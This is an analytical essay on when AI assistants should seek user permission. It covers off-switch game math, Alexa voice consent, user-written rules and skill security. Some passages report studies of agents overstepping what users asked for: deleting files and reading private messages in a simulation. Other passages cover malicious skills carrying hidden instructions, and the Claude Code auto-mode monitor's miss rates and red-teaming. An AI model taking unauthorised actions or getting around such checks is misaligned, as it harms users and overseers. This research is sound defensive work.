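Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a related choice. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person, U, which may be negative. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, which has value 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

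Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E denotes expected value, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U to them. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. If the person always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the person. A robot that is unsure what the person wants therefore has a reason to let them decide.

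To apply this to permissions, we score a refusal as 0, a grant the user wants as +5 and a grant they don't want as −50. At p = 0.9, with considered answers, Δ is 4.5. The game has no penalty for waiting, so we subtract 1 for the question. That leaves 3.5, which matches the advantage of asking over refusing in the table. If half the refusers say yes by reflex, Δ falls to 2 at p = 0.9 and to −10 at p = 0.5.

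Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same general pattern, in which a robot gains less from deferring to a person as the person makes more mistakes and as the robot becomes surer of what they want. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no other passenger. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

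Their model of human error fits permission requests less well, because it assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

A larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, a user would accept the grant worth −50 less than 1% of the time, but would turn down the one worth +5 about 38% of the time. A user who approves by reflex, however, accepts the harmful grant and rarely refuses the useful one, so a builder who used this formula would overestimate how much protection a question gives.

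The game also implies that a robot should bypass a person who makes mistakes if it is certain enough of what they want. An assistant shouldn't draw that conclusion about permissions its user never delegated. Its certainty could also be mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent is difficult to correct, while an underconfident one is ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that a robot with too much uncertainty defers too often to be of much use.

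### Mistakes that can be undone

The numbers in the example are for a request where the user can reverse a wrong no but not a wrong yes. Other requests need different numbers, and those below are again illustrative, with c = 1.

| Request | G | R | Ask between, a = 0 | Ask between, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill wants the user's contacts | 50 | 5 | 0.20 and 0.98 | 0.87 and 0.96 |
| An app wants to send notifications, which the user can easily turn off | 3 | 5 | 0.20 and 0.67 | Never |
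| A clinic needs medical records for an appointment today | 50 | 50 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.35 and 0.96 |

If users often answer by reflex, the assistant should decide about the notifications without asking, granting the request if p is above 0.375 and refusing otherwise. For the clinic, refusing is no longer a safe default. At p = 0.5, refusing has an expected loss of 25 and asking has one of 13.5, so asking is better even though half the users who would refuse say yes by reflex.

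In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present REVOIR, a method that compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and letting the user correct the result. They tested it on ambiguous questions, with and without the chance to correct an answer. In a comparison using a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed less total input from the user, counting questions and corrections, when corrections were possible. The other methods asked more questions and also received corrections.

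A user can correct an assistant's wrong answer as soon as they read it, but they may not notice that it has granted a permission, and withdrawing the permission may not undo the harm. When setting G, a builder should therefore count the harm that would remain after whatever correction the user could realistically make.

An assistant can sometimes lower G by granting less. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. An assistant could similarly grant only an approximate location or one-time access, if that is enough for the task.

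### Putting numbers on the costs

The rule needs only the ratios between losses, so a builder can ask how many needless questions a user would accept to avoid one wrong grant of a certain kind. This answers the objection that nobody knows how to measure a wrong grant in units of annoyance. Rough answers may be good enough. For example, at p = 0.5 and a = 0.5, the loss from asking is 7.25 if G is 25 and 26 if G is 100, while the loss from refusing is 2.5 in both cases, so refusing is better than asking at either value of G.

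Builders can also set the thresholds directly, without first estimating how bad each outcome is. LookOut let users do either. Horvitz points out that these thresholds still imply a view about how bad the outcomes are. For example, an assistant that asks only when the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 treats a wrong yes and a wrong no as equally bad, provided users think before they answer. A builder who wouldn't defend that view should change the thresholds.

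Expected costs also leave out people's attitudes to risk. A 10% chance of losing 50 and a 0.01% chance of losing 50,000 both have an expected cost of 5, but many people would pay more to avoid the second. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews evidence that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations. It distinguishes proxy agents, which copy their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose developers set or tightly limit those attitudes. For permissions, a developer could combine the two by setting a minimum level of caution for severe harms and letting users choose a stricter one.

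G also counts only harm to the user, so a low G is not a sufficient reason to share other people's data.

### When the probability is wrong

The rule relies on p being calibrated, meaning that users would grant about 98 in 100 of the requests to which the assistant gives a p of 0.98. Small errors in p matter a lot when p is high. With G = 50, the average loss from an automatic yes is 1 if 2 in 100 are wrong, but 3.5 if 7 in 100 are wrong, which is roughly the error rate of the best predictor described earlier. Asking would then be better, if users consider their answers. A builder needs hundreds of cases to distinguish such small error rates reliably.

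Reflexive answers in the training data also make predictions of p too high. If users would grant a request with probability p, the share who say yes when asked is

q = p + a(1 − p)

If half of users want to grant a request and half of the others say yes by reflex, 75% of the recorded answers are yes. A predictor that matches the records perfectly will give 0.75 when the right value is 0.5. If the builder knows *a*, the share of those other users who say yes by reflex, they can convert the predictor's estimate *q* to the corrected value *p* = (*q* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). This assumes that *a* was the same when the records were made.

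Chow's rule has the same weakness. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that it is optimal only if the classifier's confidence scores are the true probabilities, and they recommend against using it with scores estimated from data. They prefer to choose thresholds based on the costs and the classifier's observed rates of correct and incorrect decisions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class to deal with errors in the probabilities. A builder could similarly set separate thresholds for yes and no, using requests for which the user's considered answer is known.

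Before the assistant uses p, it should check whether the request resembles the data behind the prediction. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, which the classifier can't reliably assign to one class, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in its training data. A predictor may give a novel request a p of 0.99 simply because its training data contained nothing similar.

### The cost of asking over a day

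The burden of a question, c, also depends on when the assistant asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask during long tasks, cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects the outcome of a task, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. If bad timing raises c from 1 to 3, the range for asking shrinks from 0.20–0.98 to 0.60–0.94, even if users consider their answers.

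Each question may also make the answers to later ones less reliable. Suppose that asking one more question now raises the share of reflexive answers by half a percentage point for each of the next 20 questions. If p is 0.9 for all of them, the expected loss from each rises by 0.005 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.025, or 0.5 in total. This raises the expected loss from asking the extra question from 1 to 1.5. These numbers are invented too, but they show how considering each question separately can understate the total loss from asking over a day.

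### How language-model agents decide when to ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then predicts the likely answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve its final decision. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

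Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one comparison on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, with a penalty of 0.20 per question, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The model's probabilities were also less well calibrated for diagnoses, where the stakes were higher, than for guessing animals.

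Another approach is to choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question's value by how far the answer moves the model's beliefs towards the user's true goal. This measure doesn't include how bad different mistakes are. An assistant is most uncertain about a permission at p = 0.5, but in our example with considered answers, asking helps most at p = 0.91, where yes and no are equally bad choices. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of REVOIR based on information gain and another method based on uncertainty. With one of the models, both were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

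Telling a model to ask when necessary doesn't seem to be enough. Dong and colleagues found that this gave inconsistent results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when they set its reasoning effort above "low". It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to consider whether it had understood the user. A builder should probably have separate software compare yes, no and a question.

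REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples from other users, it satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. But in its main tests, language models played the users and answered according to the preferences they had been given, and hurried people may not answer according to their own.

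Both methods could allow for reflexive answers, because they estimate how likely each answer is for each thing the user might want. A builder could use *a* instead of 0 as the probability that a user who would refuse says yes. That change alone isn't enough, since both methods assume that the agent can choose any action after hearing the answer, and at p = 0.5 and a = 0.5 they would put the loss from asking at 3.5. For an assistant that has to obey a yes, the calculation would need to fix the action that follows each answer, which gives the true loss of 13.5.

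## Asking so that the answer reflects what the user wants

The more users approve by reflex, the less a permission request protects them. A builder can't make users less tired or hurried, but can decide when the assistant asks, what the request contains and what the user loses by refusing.

### Why people answer without considering the question

Liu and Malkin (2022), in *Effects of Privacy Permissions on User Choices in Voice Assistant App Stores*, built a simulated app store for an imaginary voice assistant that listens all the time. They explained the device and its privacy protections to 214 people, then let them browse 18 apps and install any they would use. Each app's page had a permissions section that participants could open. Only 29% of them opened one.

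Most participants still cared about privacy. Each tried two of three versions of the assistant. In one, every app received all speech. In another, apps received only speech on their own topic, and in the third, the device sent an app only the speech it needed. When Liu and Malkin asked participants why they preferred one version, 57% cited its stronger privacy features.

Those preferences affected what people installed only if they had looked at permissions. In the second round, people who had opened a permissions section installed an average of 2.5 apps when apps heard everything and 5.7 when apps received only what they needed. Everyone else installed an average of 3.9 and 5.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first round, the version barely affected how many apps people installed, perhaps because a privacy protection is hard to judge without another to compare it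 with.

Participants who skipped the permissions section may have missed little, because they had already read a description of the device's protections and none of the apps requested anything inappropriate. Skipping the section is therefore somewhat different from approving a request by reflex. But the result suggests that most people won't read information they have to look for.

On the web, consent seems closer to reflexive approval. Seymour and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on verbal consent, cite studies in which the design of a consent dialog significantly changed how many people accepted. If a different layout changes someone's answer, the answer probably didn't come from a settled preference. They also cite evidence that almost all the written material people receive before consenting is too complex to understand easily.

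Fatigue is one cause. People face many complicated privacy decisions that have little immediate effect on them, so they stop thinking about each one. An Alexa user interviewed for *Privacy by Voice* (Sabir et al., 2026) expected people to click through frequent warnings as they do the terms and conditions in an installer, where "we just click next next next".

Another cause is resignation. Someone may read a request, understand it, dislike it and still say yes because refusing seems pointless. Seymour and colleagues call this "dejected acceptance" and recommend that privacy notices come with meaningful choices. Asking fewer questions should reduce fatigue, but it won't help a resigned user unless they can refuse and still get something useful.

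### How Alexa asks for consent aloud

Amazon's Alexa used to send users to a phone app whenever a skill requested their personal data. In 2021, Amazon introduced "voice-forward consent", which lets users approve these requests by speaking. Its documentation uses an imaginary taxi skill called Ride Hailer as an example.

The user opens the Ride Hailer skill and asks to go to the Space Needle. The skill explains that it needs their name, current location and mobile number to find a ride, then hands over to Alexa's own software. Alexa asks whether the user gives Ride Hailer permission to access those three items, and says they can answer "I approve" or "no". The user approves. The skill then quotes a fare of fifteen dollars and asks whether to book the ride.

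According to Amazon's *Voice-Forward Consent API Reference*, the skill receives one of four results: the user accepted, declined, didn't answer within eight seconds, or has to continue in the phone app, for example because Alexa didn't recognise their voice. For some data, Alexa also requires a PIN or a one-time password, as Amazon's *Use Voice-Forward Consent in Your Alexa Skill* explains.

Parts of this design are good. Silence produces its own result, so a skill need not treat it as an answer. "I approve" also sounds very different from "no", which matters because one of Sabir and colleagues' interviewees worried that an assistant might mistake a "no" for a "yes".

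The order in which Ride Hailer requests information is a worse problem. It could calculate a fare from the pick-up point and the destination, yet the user gives a name and a phone number before hearing the price. If the skill requested the location first and the name and phone number at booking, someone who found the fare too high could leave without sharing those two details.

### Objections to spoken consent

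*Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) raises several objections to Alexa's method. The first is time pressure, because Alexa repeats its question if the user hasn't answered within eight seconds. *Consent on the Fly* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022), a workshop paper, adds that this doesn't normally end the conversation but does train people to reply quickly.

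Alexa also asks in the middle of a task, after the user has opened the skill and given a destination. Refusing will probably end the interaction, so many people will approve to avoid starting again with another skill.

A spoken permission request can convey only a little information. The Ride Hailer request takes about twenty seconds but names only the skill and the data. It doesn't name the developer or make clear whether the skill will receive the speaker's data or the account holder's, although Amazon's system distinguishes the two. Alexa also leaves the skill to explain what it will do with the data, and that explanation may be inaccurate.

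The user has to give one answer for all three items, so they can't share their location but withhold their phone number. Seymour and colleagues list finer choices as a question for further research. One of the experts they later consulted warned that such choices can backfire, because companies have used long lists of cookie options to discourage people from opting out.

On Alexa, withdrawing consent is harder than giving it. Users can grant a permission by voice, but to withdraw it they have to find the right page of the phone app, and Alexa doesn't tell them this.

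Finally, the user can't hear whether Alexa's software or a skill is speaking, because both use the same voice. A skill could therefore imitate the official question without involving Alexa's consent system. That wouldn't give the skill access to the user's Amazon account, but the user could mistake a developer's claims for Amazon's.

### What the experts recommended

Seymour and colleagues suggest that Amazon remove the time limit, give the system and the skills voices that users can tell apart, and let users withdraw consent by speaking. Developers would have to justify each use of data, and Amazon would check the justification when it certified the skill.

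For the 2023 paper, they put 41 possible requirements to eight experts from research, industry and policy. The experts strongly agreed on seven.

- The assistant should explain how to withdraw consent.
- It should provide voice commands for withdrawing it.
- It should require a clear statement of approval.
- It should disclose whether the data will be used for tracking.
- Its consent questions should be clearly distinct from the skill's own speech, for example in a different voice.
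- Every skill that uses verbal consent should publish a privacy policy.
- The platform should keep checking that the links to those policies work.

The experts disagreed about how much the assistant should say about who would receive the data and for what purpose. They thought this information was relevant but doubted that people would listen to all of it. The assistant could instead keep its question short and let the user ask follow-up questions, such as who will get the data. The experts were cautiously positive about this but worried that an assistant might answer inaccurately. A builder could limit that risk by supporting only a few questions and taking the answers from the statement the developer submitted for certification.

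They were less keen on another idea from the 2022 paper, which was for the assistant to ask weeks or months later whether the user still consents. One expert expected regular renewals to cause the same fatigue and inattention as other consent questions.

Seymour and colleagues also recommend asking only where the user has a real choice. A taxi service can't collect someone without knowing where they are, so a yes-or-no question about location suggests a choice that doesn't exist. They propose instead a short notice that the skill will access the user's address, with the reason and how to close the skill. Users then hear fewer questions, and when they do hear one, they know that they can refuse and carry on.

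### Whether Alexa still asks this way

As of October 2026, Amazon's technical reference for voice-forward consent is still online, and Amazon's *Deprecated Features*, updated on August 17, 2026, does not list it among the withdrawn features. But Amazon's newer generative-AI assistant, Alexa+, handles permissions differently, and these documents don't prove that spoken consent works on it. *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Amazon began moving some Prime members to Alexa+ in January 2026 without asking them first. Amazon's *Turn Alexa Skills On or Off* indicates that the older skills remain available in the Alexa+ Store.

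Users again grant permissions on their phones for new Alexa+ services, which are called add-ons. According to Amazon's *Permissions*, updated in July 2026, Alexa+ asks the user to open the Alexa app to grant an add-on access, and the user can revoke that access there. To book a ride, the user now first links their account and grants permissions, if they haven't already. Alexa+ then offers rides and asks the user to confirm, according to Amazon's *How to Book Rides with Alexa+*.

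Using the app addresses some of the objections to spoken consent, because people can take their time and can give and withdraw permission in one place. But they have to pick up a phone during a hands-free task, and a hurried user can approve a written list as quickly as a spoken one.

### Which spoken notices people prefer

A skill can also get personal data by asking the user to say it. Alexa's permission system protects data already in the user's Amazon account, but a user who recites a phone number when a skill asks for it gives the skill the number without any permission check. Sabir and colleagues cite an analysis of 65,000 Alexa skills in which 21.7% showed suspicious data collection, with requests that their functions didn't justify.

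In interviews with 21 Alexa users, about half hadn't realised that skills came from other companies. One discovered during the interview that the "brown noise" she played was a skill and not part of Alexa. Most wanted a warning before they gave a skill personal information, but some worried that frequent warnings would be a nuisance.

Sabir and colleagues then made videos of a to-do list skill with 20 different warnings and showed them to 160 people. For half of them, the skill asked for a phone number to text them reminders. For the rest, it asked for a home address, which a to-do list doesn't need, to "complete the profile". Each person watched a version without a warning and five with one, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like Alexa to adopt each warning. These are the average ratings for the warnings that used sound alone.

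| Voice | Timing | Waits for permission? | Phone number | Home address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa's | Before the request | Yes | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Alexa's | Before the request | No | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Alexa's | After the user's answer | No | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Different | Before the request | Yes | 3.33 | 3.30 |
| Different | Before the request | No | 2.62 | 3.25 |
| Different | After the user's answer | No | 2.51 | 2.60 |

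Participants preferred to hear the warning in Alexa's usual voice and before the skill requested the data, and both effects were statistically significant. Adding a phone notification made no clear difference. The researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of waiting for permission from the effect of timing, because a warning can only wait if it comes before the request. Even so, participants rated warnings in Alexa's voice that waited for permission as the least inconvenient, so they apparently didn't mind an interruption that let them opt out.

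The study measured what people liked but didn't measure what they understood. Participants watched someone else's conversation, with none of their own data at stake, and the researchers didn't test whether a warning changed anyone's answer. The warning was also vague. It described the data that the skill would request and send to third-party developers only as "some personal information", and it didn't name the developers. One participant wanted Alexa to specify that it meant their home address.

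The experts wanted a distinct voice for consent, but participants preferred Alexa's voice. The experiment changed only the voice of the warning, while the skill still sounded like Alexa. A platform could instead keep Alexa's voice for consent questions and give skills another voice, as one interviewee suggested. This would meet the experts' requirement without the change that participants disliked. It still needs testing, since Seymour and colleagues warn that people may take each new voice for a separate assistant.

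A platform can give these warnings only if it can detect when a skill is requesting personal data. Sabir and colleagues point to an existing detector, Skipper, that catches nearly all such requests and has a false-positive rate of 2.11%.

### A poor question and a better one

Suppose the weather skill that wants to message the user's contacts is called Daily Sky. The user has just asked for a forecast, and the assistant responds:

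> Daily Sky needs your contacts to give you the best experience. Say "I approve" to continue to your forecast.

A user who wanted to think about this would be missing six things.

1. Who receives the data. The skill's name isn't enough, because many people take skills for part of the assistant. The question should name the company behind it.
2. What the company can do with the data. The assistant mentions the contacts but not the messages.
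3. The purpose. "The best experience" would fit any request. When the task doesn't need the data, the purpose may decide the user's answer, so it should stay in the question even if that makes it longer.
4. The duration. The user can't tell whether they are approving one use or permanent access.
5. What happens if they refuse. The wording implies that they won't get a forecast, which is false if the skill works without the contacts.
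6. How to refuse. The assistant offers only one reply. A no should take no more effort than a yes, and the assistant should remember it. One of Sabir and colleagues' interviewees objected to systems that keep prompting people who have already declined several times.

A better assistant gives the forecast first. Then it asks:

> Fairwind, the company that makes Daily Sky, also wants to read your contacts and send them adverts for the skill. It would keep this access until you withdraw it. Your forecasts work without this access. You can say "I approve" or "no".

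This takes about 16 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, slightly less than the Ride Hailer request. If the user approves, the assistant can then give the command for withdrawing access, so people who refuse don't have to listen to it. On a screen, the same text fits in a small dialog with two equally prominent buttons.

This wording is an untested illustration, and the assistant needs a source for the facts in it. If Fairwind writes the text, it can leave out the adverts. The platform should therefore write the question from a declaration it has checked, and should test whether the skill works after a refusal. If Daily Sky won't run without the contacts, the platform has to state that in the question. The assistant could then offer its own forecast, since even an honest question may not help a resigned user if refusing leaves them with no alternative.

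### Showing the predicted answer

The assistant may already predict what its user will say. Showing the user that prediction could save them effort, but it could also lead them to give an answer they otherwise wouldn't.

The studies of consent dialogs suggest the second risk is real. If button layout changes how many people accept, a line such as "You would probably allow this" could plausibly do so too. Seymour and colleagues' experts considered nudging incompatible with informed consent. One objected that nudging bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and another pointed out that it can just as easily push people towards a dangerous skill. These are opinions, and the dialog studies didn't test showing users a prediction, so the evidence justifies caution but isn't conclusive.

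Even a small effect from displaying the prediction would matter. In the earlier example, a wrong yes was as bad as 50 needless questions. Suppose 90% of users would grant a request on reflection, and displaying the prediction raises the share of the other 10% who approve by reflex from 20% to 40%. The expected loss from each question then rises by 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1, as much as the loss from the interruption itself. These approvals would also enter the user's history, where they would seem to confirm the prediction.

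Telling the user about their past decisions is probably safer than recommending an answer. "You refused to share your contacts with another skill in March" gives the user a fact they can check and compare with the request. The assistant should mention only decisions that the user considered at the time, because citing a hurried approval would make another one seem more justified than it is.

The assistant can also withhold its prediction until the user has answered. If the user says yes when the assistant confidently predicted no, it can ask once more: "You usually keep your contacts private. Do you want to share them this time?" One of Sabir and colleagues' interviewees wanted an extra confirmation like this because it is easy to give away sensitive information in the flow of a conversation. Asking again only after surprising answers keeps the number of questions down. Questioning only a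 surprising yes pushes people towards refusing, which is reasonable when a wrong yes is much worse than a wrong no. If a clinic needs medical records today, the assistant should also question a surprising no.

### When to ask, and how much at once

Seymour and colleagues cite research which found that people grant more smartphone permissions when asked in the middle of a task, especially when the app gives a poor reason or none. People may understand a request better at that point, because they can see what the data is for, but better understanding should make them less willing to accept a poor reason. Pressure to finish the task seems a likelier explanation. Seymour and colleagues treat the finding as an argument for returning to decisions made before the task begins.

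The best time to ask for data depends on whether the task needs it. If it does, the assistant can request each item at the step that requires it, as with the taxi skill's fare. If it doesn't, the request should wait until the user has what they asked for. A question after the forecast still comes before any data has left the device, unlike the late warnings that Sabir and colleagues' participants disliked, which came after they had given up the data.

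Combining several requests into one interrupts users less, but it can force them to accept something they would refuse. Suppose 90% of users would share each of three items, and their answers are independent. Only 0.9³, or about 73%, would share all three. With a single yes or no, the other 27% must either grant something they don't want to share or give up the service. In practice, someone who refuses one item is more likely to refuse the others too, so fewer than 27% would face this choice, but the percentage would grow with a longer list.

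The assistant can reasonably cover several items in one question if they go to the same recipient for the same purpose and the service needs all of them, since refusing any one would end the task. Optional items need their own answers. On a phone, the assistant could show several optional items together at a quiet moment, each with its own yes and no. A voice assistant should ask about one and leave the rest for the screen, because three or four separate choices are hard to follow by ear.

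It is less clear how often the assistant should ask again. Of Sabir and colleagues' 160 participants, 63 wanted a warning only the first time they used a skill, 60 at every request for personal information, and 31 occasionally. No single frequency would suit most of them, so the user should be able to choose. Two people suggested a warning only when the skill requests a new type of information, which is a sensible default if the assistant also asks again when the recipient, purpose or duration changes.

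## Using standing rules and waiting when the user is away

Agents can now work for hours on their own, so a permission request may come up while the user is asleep and can't answer even a well-worded question. Users can settle some requests beforehand with a standing rule, an instruction for a whole kind of request, such as "allow", "ask me first" or "never". If no rule settles a request, the assistant can defer it, leaving it unanswered until the user can decide and continuing with work that doesn't depend on it.

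### Why a general rule misses cases

Suppose a user tells an assistant never to delete anything, then asks it to tidy their inbox. The rule stops the assistant from moving an obvious advert to the trash, which is part of the task. If the user changes the rule to allow deletions, the assistant can also permanently delete an old work timesheet that the user never mentioned and that has nothing to do with the task.

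*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) included both deletions in a test of whether users' own rules protect them. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant went beyond those tasks by trying to call the airport, buy travel insurance, buy a lounge pass, delete the timesheet, announce the trip publicly, read the user's bank transactions, and read the user's private messages.

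One group approved or denied every action. In another, a language model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The last group set four rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

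| Who decided | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Questions per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's rules, then the participant | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Its difference from the group that decided everything was statistically significant, but its difference from the model's group was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of questions but didn't reliably save time over a single day.

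The rules protected people so little because participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Of the 245 unrequested actions in this group, "Never" rules blocked 31 and "Do it automatically" rules let 15 through. The assistant asked about the other 199, and participants approved 133 of them (67%), compared with 40% in the group that decided everything.

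Those two approval rates aren't quite comparable. People who had chosen "Never" for private information weren't asked about it, so those who were asked were probably more lenient. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% in the table includes everything the "Never" rules blocked. Yan also recruited some participants for the rules group later than the others, but found a similar gap without them.

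Most surprisingly, only 10 of the 35 participants chose "Never" for private information, even though it would have blocked both actions in that category without interfering with any task. Of the 23 who chose "Ask me first", 17 later let the assistant read their private messages. Their choice of "Ask me first" was still reasonable, because they couldn't have known beforehand that no task would need private information.

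Users may want an action they didn't request. Nearly everybody approved the call to the airport, and they may have been glad of it. Better evidence of mistaken approvals comes from the questions participants answered before the day began, which described similar actions in general terms. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never do something, but under their rule the assistant later asked them whether to do it. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details, and nobody had real money or messages at stake.

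### Rules that settle something

Under an "ask me first" rule, an assistant working overnight has nobody to answer its questions, even though the rule looks like a cautious compromise. Yan suggests that the interface show users which actions the assistant would ask about before they choose a rule.

Narrower rules would make it easier to choose "allow" or "never". A rule such as "Spend up to $40 on transport I asked you to book" would have covered the airport ride but not the insurance or the lounge pass. With *AC4A*, a user can write, for example, that the assistant may see their July calendar, and the system turns this into a formal permission that the user can check and change. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a planning tool that lets people rehearse and refine their rules on simulated cases, and evaluated it with ten people over two days.

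The assistant could propose rules too. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the assistant could offer to allow them while still asking about new recipients. The user should have to confirm the rule, or a habit of approving without thinking could become a standing rule.

People who face frequent permission prompts may write rules mainly to stop them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule to allow certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Yan's participants supervised the assistant for only a few minutes, so they had much less reason to write rules to avoid prompts.

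A rule also depends on software that can tell which actions it covers. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools into categories by reading their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%. Withholding access is safer for important rules, because an assistant without the user's card details can't make a purchase even if the software misclassifies it.

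### How an earlier yes stretches

A user can also create a broad standing rule by accident. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines agent skills, an add-on format that Anthropic introduced in 2025 and several dozen agent products have adopted. Each skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run.

When someone installs a skill, they approve its description and perhaps read its instructions, but the skill can then direct the agent to do anything the agent is able to do, including changing files and connecting to the internet. The approval also carries over to every later session. In one case, a skill described as a tool for converting images to GIFs downloaded and ran ransomware. Users who approved it had no reason to think they were allowing it to download other programs.

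The approval also still applies after the skill changes. It is tied to the skill's identity rather than to the version the user saw, so an author can publish a harmless skill, wait for people to install it and then alter it. Anyone who takes over the author's account can do the same. Li and colleagues point out that nothing notifies the user of the change.

Skill authors can list the tools a skill may use, but the standard doesn't require products to enforce the list. Claude Code takes the list into account, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it. A skill's stated limits may therefore give no protection to a user who installed it because of them.

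A builder could guard against changes to an approved skill by storing a fingerprint of its files and suspending the approval when the files no longer match it. This would interrupt users for trivial corrections as well as dangerous changes. It also wouldn't catch anything the skill downloads while running, so the assistant would still have to check what the skill does.

### Allowing an action once or for a session

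Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, propose software that checks each action a skill takes against a list before the action runs. Each skill comes with its own list, which states the permissions it needs and any limits on them, such as reading files only in the current project. For sensitive actions, the user can choose "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Deny".

"Allow this session" keeps the limits of the original permission. If a user lets a skill read files in one project for the session, the software stops prompting the user about those files, but the skill still can't read files elsewhere. The format also has a field for an expiry time, so an approval can end before the session does.

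Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills with hidden malicious instructions, using three coding agents. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. One agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 97.6% to 78.0%, while the other two did as well as before.

No users took part in this evaluation. The software automatically approved every request that a skill had declared, and Pan and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound because a real user might refuse some of them. That is true of declared requests, but their design also sends some undeclared requests to the user, whereas the tests blocked undeclared actions. A user who approves those by reflex could have less protection than the tests suggest. The researchers also wrote the permission lists themselves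 from clean versions of the skills, whereas a malicious author would write a less honest list.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode replaces most approvals with an automated check, so Claude can keep working while the user is away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that a separate model reviews actions that could do damage and allows those it judges safe. If it blocks an action, Claude has to find a safer way to continue and may not try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user what to do, or ends the run if it has no way to ask.

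The check receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't get an action approved by arguing for it. The check treats anything Claude chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user agrees.

At that time, users approved 93% of prompts, slightly below the later 97%. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 harmless actions overnight would be wrongly blocked about four times. The check also let through 17% of 52 real actions Anthropic had collected in which Claude went beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

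In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the check gave too much weight to a single earlier approval. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

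Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users in July 2026, shortly before it became the default on several plans. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check to help Anthropic strengthen it, and that the share of these attacks the check missed then fell from 12% to 7%. The check now has a list of actions it should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode also sets aside users' broadest "allow" rules.

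The check blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the August tester study and missed 17% in March, but these figures can't be compared directly. The August commands were plainly dangerous, while the March cases came from real work in which the user had often said something that sounded like approval.

### What to do when nobody can answer

An assistant that meets an unsettled request while its user is away can go through these steps.

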